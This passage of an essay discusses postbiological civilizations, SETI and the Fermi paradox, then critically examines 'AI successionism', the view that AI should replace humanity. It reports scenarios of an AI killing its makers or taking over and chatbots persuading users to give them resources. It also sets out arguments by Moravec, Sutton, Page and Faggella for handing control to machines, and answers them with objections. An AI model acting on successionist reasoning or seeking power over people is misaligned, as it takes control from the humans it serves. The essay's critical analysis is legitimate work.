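| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Direct radio contact is unlikely |

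He then concluded that only one civilization in a million is biological, on the grounds that the biological stage lasts about a thousand years and intelligence has had a billion or more in which to develop. He gave no formula. The following one is a reconstruction, which assumes that civilizations have been arising at a steady rate for long enough that the numbers in each stage have settled down:

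biological share = b / (b + fp)

Here b is the length of the biological stage in years, p is the length of the machine stage in years, and f is the fraction of civilizations that reach the machine stage. The more time civilizations spend in a stage, the more of them will be in it at any moment.

| b | p | f | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 | One in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | One in a million | One half |
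| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | One in 11 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | One in 10 | One half |

Dick's figure requires every civilization to make the transition and the machines to last a billion years. His broader claim, that most civilizations are postbiological, requires only that fp be greater than b. If machine civilizations last a billion years, slightly more than one success in a million attempts at the transition is enough.

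The billion-year figure is therefore the one to question. A machine civilization with a 1 percent risk of destruction per century would last 10,000 years on average, and to average a billion years it would need a risk of one in ten million per century. Dick could answer that machines can repair themselves, tolerate vacuum and radiation, and spread out until no single disaster reaches them all. Those abilities make a very low risk of accidental destruction believable, but the machines might also fight one another.

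The formula also leaves out civilizations that survive without becoming machines. If one in a hundred stayed biological for a billion years, and the rest became machines that lasted just as long, about 1 percent of all civilizations would be biological. That is 10,000 times Dick's figure, although the large majority would still be machines.

### Where to look for machines

Dick thought a postbiological universe would require a different approach to searching for extraterrestrial intelligence. Machines don't need liquid water or a mild climate, so the search need not be limited to planets around Sun-like stars, or even to planets. Machines may send radio signals to one another, but he doubted they would bother to address beings as undeveloped as humans. Astronomers might have to intercept these signals, which are harder to detect than a beam pointed at Earth.

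He also thought that machines driven to acquire knowledge would be more interested in receiving signals from biological species than in sending their own. They might be nearby, studying us as anthropologists study human origins. Anyone composing a message to extraterrestrials should therefore consider how an AI would read it, though the two kinds of mind might be too different to communicate at all. Dick saw a trade-off for SETI, since there are few civilizations to find if they are short-lived, but we may not understand them if they are long-lived.

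Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, came to a similar view. *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010) describes his proposal that SETI should shift its focus from biology to artificial intelligence. One of his reasons is that computers followed radio so quickly on Earth. "By 1900 you had radio; by 1945 you had computers", he says in Popular Science's *Our first contact with aliens might be with their robots*. A species whose radio signals we can detect has thus probably built intelligent machines already or is close to doing so. IFLScience also quotes his argument that if humans can do it, "some extraterrestrials will have already done it", so any visitor will be synthetic. Going from "some" to "any" requires the further assumption that machines travel between stars far more easily than organisms do, which seems likely.

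In 2006 the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the computer scientist Robert Bradbury tried to work out where the machines would live. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, began from the Intelligence Principle and added a law of physics. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

minimum energy per bit = kT ln 2

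T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, the limit is about 110 times higher.

Starlight warms objects inside the galaxy, but it weakens toward the edge. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore suggested that computing civilizations would migrate outward, traveling slowly as compact stores of data. The outskirts also have fewer exploding stars. Too far out, matter would run short, so the most likely home is a ring around the rim of the Milky Way.

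Moving outward improves a machine's efficiency only slowly. In the outermost regions, by Ćirković and Bradbury's own scaling, a machine has to go four times as far from the galactic center to double its efficiency. The limit applies to erasing information, so a computer designed to erase very little could in principle avoid most of this energy use wherever it was. Ćirković and Bradbury themselves said the most controversial of their eight assumptions was that advanced civilizations of every kind will try to process information as efficiently as possible.

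Shostak would look in nearly the opposite places. According to Popular Science's *Search For Aliens Should Include Intelligent Machines, Says SETI Astronomer* (2010), he favored the centers of galaxies and hot young stars, where energy and matter are plentiful. The disagreement is about whether machines would want the most computing per joule or the most computing in total. The hottest stars are many thousands of times as luminous as the Sun, which outweighs a 110-fold gain in efficiency. But they burn out within a few million years, so a civilization planning to last a billion years would have to keep moving.

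Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that radio searches of nearby stars would find nothing. The searches have found nothing so far, but the result would be the same if nobody were there. Ćirković and Bradbury also suggested that astronomers look for waste heat in infrared light, including at the edges of other spiral galaxies. This is a better test because an uninhabited galaxy would not produce that heat.

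### Why the sky is quiet

Long-lived machines make the Fermi paradox harder to resolve, because they are better suited to crossing the galaxy than people are. The paradox, named for the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that a civilization could have crossed the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age, yet none seems to have done so. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a ten-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the galactic disk in ten million years. Accelerating the probe to that speed would take about as much energy as the sunlight that falls in nine hours on one square kilometer of collectors in space near Earth. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping has extended the paradox to travel between galaxies, which machines could presumably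 also endure.

Perhaps AI destroys civilizations before they get that far. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI advances much faster than space travel, so disaster strikes while a species still lives on one planet. With optimistic values for the other terms of the Drake equation, the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way is about 0.01 times L, the number of years a civilization remains detectable. If L is 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two at a time.

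This would be a serious objection to Dick, because it makes f close to zero, but only if the machines perish too. Garrett describes a nuclear war fought with automated weapons, which could destroy both the machines and their makers. He also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with an engineered virus, which would leave the kind of civilization Dick predicted, free to spread. Garrett's optimistic values also matter. He notes that biologists prefer figures many orders of magnitude smaller, and with those the galaxy would be silent even without AI. He has since suggested a gentler explanation, reported in heise online's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations' Communication Undetectable for Too Short a Time?*. AI might improve a civilization's technology so quickly that we could detect its signals for only a few decades, however long the civilization lasted.

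Dick answered the paradox by arguing that machines would not have the psychology of biological beings. Ćirković developed this in *Against the Empire* (2008), arguing that becoming postbiological removes most biological motives, including the urge to expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio agree in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. They expect organic intelligence to be a brief phase before machines take over, and they suggest that its successors, no longer subject to natural selection, might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" in deep space. In their view, any signal we picked up would probably be a by-product or a malfunction.

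*Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* disputes the claim that AI would escape evolution. Natural selection doesn't require genes. If machines copy themselves with variations, and some variants make more copies or claim more resources, those variants will become common whatever their designers intended. Moravec expected this to happen among his "Exes". Contemplative machines could prevent this selection only by controlling how they reproduce, everywhere and for a very long time. Most civilizations staying quiet wouldn't explain why we see no sign of any, because a single expansionist civilization could fill the galaxy.

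Ivliev also disagrees with the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers would see little point in expansion motivated by prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that sending out a few cheap probes is a sensible way to preserve knowledge and guard against disaster, and concludes that old civilizations capable of sending them probably never arose within reach of us. Their absence nearby would not refute Dick, who argued only about what civilizations become if they exist.

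Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that the silence means intelligent species have too few children and die out, and that their machines then stop working because machines never become conscious. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to mine an asteroid, repair itself and build another probe, and we can't tell from the silence whether such a machine would feel anything.

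In *Alien minds* (2015), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that the most sophisticated civilizations will be postbiological and superintelligent, but she treats whether such an intelligence could have conscious experiences as a separate, substantive question. In another chapter, also titled *Alien Minds*, she concludes that it probably could, though we cannot be certain. Rees and Livio leave the question open. They write that we should welcome the machines' future dominance if they are conscious, but that the future looks "rather bleak" if they are not.

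## The claim that machine successors are humanity's children

Rees and Livio would judge the machines by whether they can feel anything. Moravec instead accepted them because he saw them as family. In *Robot* he called future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form", a passage that AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. If Moravec was right, losing the world to machines would be less like being conquered than like being a parent who grows old while their children do well.

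Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence. People arguing about it tend to conflate four claims: that machines will replace us, that this would be acceptable, that it would be good, and that we ought to bring it about. None follows from the one before it. Sigal Samuel's definition for Vox, which Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, covers nearly all of them. According to Samuel, successionists think that AI is our rightful heir, that keeping it down is wrong, and that we should hand over the world even if we go extinct.

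Many people accept only part of this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw rule by a benevolent AI as the only option once superintelligence arrived. He said it was "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying. His view doesn't imply that anyone should work toward such rule. Around the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denied that he or the company supports handing control to AI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one writer's estimate of support for AI control. It doesn't show how many would accept extinction, because people could live under a machine government for a very long time,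 as in Moravec's retirement plan.

### Who claims what

Moravec came close to making all four claims. In the prologue to *Mind Children*, he predicts that humans will benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. In *Robot* he added that it "behooves us" to give them every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". This is a mild duty, because it concerns when people should leave and does not require them to build their replacements.

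Hanson mainly defends the claim that succession would be acceptable. He has argued that the machines our civilization builds will be its descendants, and that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Over enough centuries, human descendants would also develop values we'd find strange, and few people think this is a reason to stop having children.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, apparently went further, though the best-known account is secondhand. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party in California. According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution" and that setting digital minds free would almost certainly turn out well. He called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring carbon-based life to silicon-based life. Musk may since have moved toward Page's view.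 *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that he posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system.) Many readers took the post as an endorsement of replacement, but the comparison doesn't imply that humans must be eliminated.

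Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain power over time. He counted "augmented humans" among the possible successors. He also made the value judgement that we should be proud of the transition. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026) says people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

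Sutton used to be more cautious. In his slides from the mid-2010s, *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90 percent and proposed sharing power with it. The first task he gave the audience was to "lose your sense of entitlement". By a 2023 talk in Toronto, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he was suggesting that AIs might become our successors and that people should not resist their rise.

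Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts a series of interviews on the subject, makes the strongest claim. He defines a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and so valuable in itself that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He thinks building one should be the ultimate goal of advanced AI. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarizes him as saying that we have a moral duty to create a superior species "and then step aside". Shapiro disagrees with Faggella, and his summary leaves out Faggella's conditions.

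The family argument, assembled from Moravec and Sutton, goes like this:

1. Intelligent machines will inherit human culture.
2. Whatever inherits our culture is our descendant.
3. What matters about a descendant is its mind, whatever its body is made of.
4. Parents should be glad when their descendants surpass them.

If machines are humanity's children, the argument goes, we should be glad when they surpass us. Faggella doesn't need this argument, because he cares about how valuable the successor is. A sufficiently valuable machine from another galaxy would serve his purpose as well as one built on Earth.

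### What machines inherit

A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so in one sense it has already inherited a culture. It is harder to say whether it has inherited any values. The writing includes both sermons and threats, and a model that predicts them well must represent what each kind of author wanted, but it can represent those values without holding them. Developers then train the model further to behave in some ways and not others, so what it acts on depends partly on their choices.

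Brin (2026) notes that language models have also passed behavioral traits to new models through hidden signals in training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists containing only numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models.

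Brin connects this with evolution's tendency to favor anything that reproduces. The owl experiment doesn't establish that connection, since no models competed and none died out. It is more relevant to kinship, because a disposition passed between closely related machines in a way no human reader would notice. A successor many generations from now might therefore get more of its temperament from earlier machines than from us.

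Sutton's own view of AI creates a bigger problem for the first premise. He told Patel that language models only mimic people, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those models. He praised AlphaZero, a game-playing program, for improving on its predecessor without using human knowledge. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, so it inherited the rules but almost nothing from the people who had played the game for centuries. If Sutton is right, the most capable machines may be the ones that inherit least from people.

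He could reply that they are still ours because we made them. But Sutton distinguishes making something from having children. In his account, plants, animals and people are "replicators", which can produce offspring without understanding how they work, while AI belongs to a coming "age of design". Designers who understand what they are making, and can change it, are more responsible for how it turns out than parents are for how their children turn out. Engineers don't yet understand neural networks that well, so today's AI is more like a child in this respect, but the resemblance is not reassuring.

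### Heirs who are not children

Inheriting a people's culture doesn't make someone their child. Rome absorbed Greek philosophy, art and literature, but in 146 BC a Roman army destroyed Corinth, killed its men and sold its women and children into slavery. The survivors had no reason to regard the Roman soldiers as their children. Adoption shows that kinship doesn't require shared genes, but adoptive parents choose a child and bring it up, and the relationship grows out of years of mutual care. People might develop a similar relationship with particular machines, but it wouldn't automatically extend to every machine that had read their books.

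Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or something alien and horrifying is "our choice". This undermines the family argument, because if we are free to decide whether the machines are our children, calling them our children can't be the reason we ought to welcome them.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who had accused Moravec's side of discussing a genocide, denied that the kinship could be real. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that human intelligence comes from living a human life, which includes having a body, growing up and expecting to die, and that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. Successionists can answer that language models have learned from the records of millions of such lives and discuss grief with more tact than many people. Weizenbaum's point still holds in a narrower form, because a machine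 might know everything that has been written about bereavement without having anyone to lose.

The third premise is stronger. If two beings had the same thoughts and feelings, it would be hard to explain why carbon should count for more than silicon. But it is difficult to know whether a machine has any feelings. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that today's AI tools are "dark inside". She objects to calling a system "superhuman" for solving problems faster, since this reduces a human being to a problem solver. Her objection also applies to Moravec's phrase "ourselves in more potent form", because a machine with no empathy or capacity for self-reflection would be a more potent form of only one human ability.

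Successionists reply that later machines may have what present ones lack. That is possible, and Vallor's confidence about present systems depends on a theory of mind that Moravec rejected. But Faggella shares more of her concern than his admirers sometimes do. He thinks a worthy successor must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, a capacity he calls autopoiesis. His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), *AI After Us*, covers both traits and whether sentience matters. If the machines were unconscious, they could spread across the galaxy with no one there to benefit.

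Taken seriously, this condition would postpone a handover for a long time. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and a machine's own report of being conscious is weak evidence when it learned to talk from conscious people. Kulveit adds that chatbots have already persuaded some users to give them resources and campaign for their rights, even though the chatbots haven't made much progress in moral philosophy. A more capable system could therefore convince us that it was worthy even if it wasn't. Since nobody could reverse the handover, Faggella's position gives even people who share his goal a strong reason to wait.

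### What parents agree to

Parents commonly hope that their children will be cleverer, richer and happier than they are, and they expect to die first. This doesn't mean they agree to let their children hasten their deaths or take their house while they still live in it. The fourth premise is plausible only if it is about being surpassed, but the successionist conclusion is usually about being replaced.

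In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark imagines machines replacing humanity gently. They offer people adorable robot children who learn from them, adopt their values and make them proud. A worldwide one-child policy gradually reduces the human population to zero, and the last generations feel very lucky. No one is murdered, but someone has to enforce the policy against people who want a second child. The comparison with parenthood works best if people freely stopped having children and left machines behind, but in that case the machines would not have replaced anyone who wanted to stay.

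Consent is also a problem because each person can consent only for themselves. Kulveit objects that most humans want their human children to inherit the future, so successionists would have to use force or trickery. Sutton suggested to Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Yet his argument that succession is inevitable assumes that no organization can speak for humanity or stop the process. People who wanted to refuse would have no way to do so, and it isn't clear how the change could then be voluntary.

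According to Rifat, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas offered reassurance at Sutton's Toronto talk by saying that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This seems wrong. Polynesian settlers hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries, and people have wiped out many other species without ill will. Agüera y Arcas may have meant that intelligence was never the motive, but these species were exterminated all the same.

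Patel argued that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them merely because they were our descendants. Good parents try to give their children decent values, and Patel thought we should do the same for AI by making it honest and unwilling to cause harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but parents usually teach a child not to hit people without settling that question first.

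### Loyalty to humans

Page's word "speciesist" comes from the animal rights movement, where it describes people who discount an animal's suffering because of its species. If a machine could suffer, it would likewise be wrong to ignore its pain just because it ran on chips. But taking a machine's interests into account doesn't oblige people to let it replace them. A person can refuse to give up their home to a more deserving family and still believe that the family's suffering matters.

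Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends this kind of loyalty. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that only biological humans could satisfy. She opposes replacing humans with machines because she prefers her own kind, much as people prefer their own families. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilized so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She accepts gradual change if each generation endorses the next, and compares it to our descent from apes. She compares the kind of replacement she rejects to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat, until the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over.

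Her critics reply that evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our rivals, which we try to suppress. They are right that an attachment isn't justified just because it is natural, but acting on that urge harms people, whereas refusing to be replaced takes nothing from a machine that doesn't exist yet. The question is harder if conscious machines with interests of their own already exist. Loyalty to humans would not then excuse keeping the machines as slaves, and Sutton is right to worry about this in his slides. But accepting that they have rights would not require people to let themselves be replaced.

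A successionist could also argue that a better mind makes the universe better, no matter who loses by it. Samuel answers that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally won't be persuaded, but the answer still shows that Page's conclusion requires a contested moral theory as well as an absence of prejudice.

### From a trend to a duty

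Sutton places AI in a sequence of four cosmic stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He described this to Patel as taking "the point of view of the universe".

Sutton's sequence leaves out most of what happens in the universe. Stars also burn out, and space is expanding so fast that distant galaxies are moving out of one another's reach, but people don't think they have a duty to advance either process. Sutton can pick out the growth of intelligence as the trend that matters only if he already believes that intelligence is good. That belief is reasonable, but his argument depends entirely on it.

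The inevitability of machine succession wouldn't give us a duty to bring it about either. If succession is certain, no one needs to bring it about. If it isn't, we have a choice, and the trend so far doesn't show which option is better. Dick's Intelligence Principle, that cultures improve intelligence wherever they can, predicts what societies will do but doesn't show that they should do it.

### How much of this comes from Moravec

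In October 2025, David A. Price wrote in The Wall Street Journal about people who are relaxed about an AI takeover. He called *Mind Children* the closest thing they have to a founding document. He called the people themselves "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Landymore's headline attributes hope to them, but the article describes them as "pretty okay" with being replaced. Price's description of the book is apt, since it presented machines as humanity's children decades before the word "successionism" became common, but it doesn't establish that today's successionists got the argument from *Mind Children*.

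Sutton has used Moravec's work on hardware and robotics. His slides reproduce Moravec's 1998 chart of computing power per $1,000, with Moravec's name on it, and he mentioned Moravec's paradox to Patel. His description of AIs as "offspring" closely resembles Moravec's, and he had very likely come across the original, but the chart alone doesn't prove that he borrowed the idea. Hanson knew Moravec's work, since the two argued about it in 1998.

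Page is not known to have credited Moravec, and Tegmark's account of one argument at a party shows at most that Page and Moravec had similar views. Faggella may well have read *Mind Children*, which is well known in his circles, but his main idea differs from Moravec's because it bases a successor's worth on its qualities rather than its ancestry.

Kulveit suggests that people who build AI while knowing the dangers feel a painful tension, and that an ideology in which they are proud parents relieves it. This tension could lead many people to the same metaphor independently, without having read it anywhere. Kulveit acknowledges that explaining why the idea spreads doesn't show that it is false, and one reader pointed out that a similar explanation could apply to the fear of AI.

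Moravec's earliest organized audience was the Extropians, a transhumanist group based in California. Members discussed his ideas on their mailing list in the 1990s, and he presented a paper at their first conference in 1994. Nobody polled the members, but the group's published principles were about people overcoming their own limits, which suggests that they were drawn to uploading because they wanted to become the successors rather than create them. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, argues that this is still the more common view in Silicon Valley, where many people who reject AI successors want "transformed versions" of human beings to displace our species. Torres therefore thinks the term "successionism" understates the threat to ordinary humans.

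The two ideas now share the name "mind children". Spinney's Guardian article *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a dinner in Silicon Valley where the host told a table of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. The story comes from one unnamed guest, who was paraphrasing the host. The host looked forward to uploading his own mind, which would not produce a child, biological or machine.
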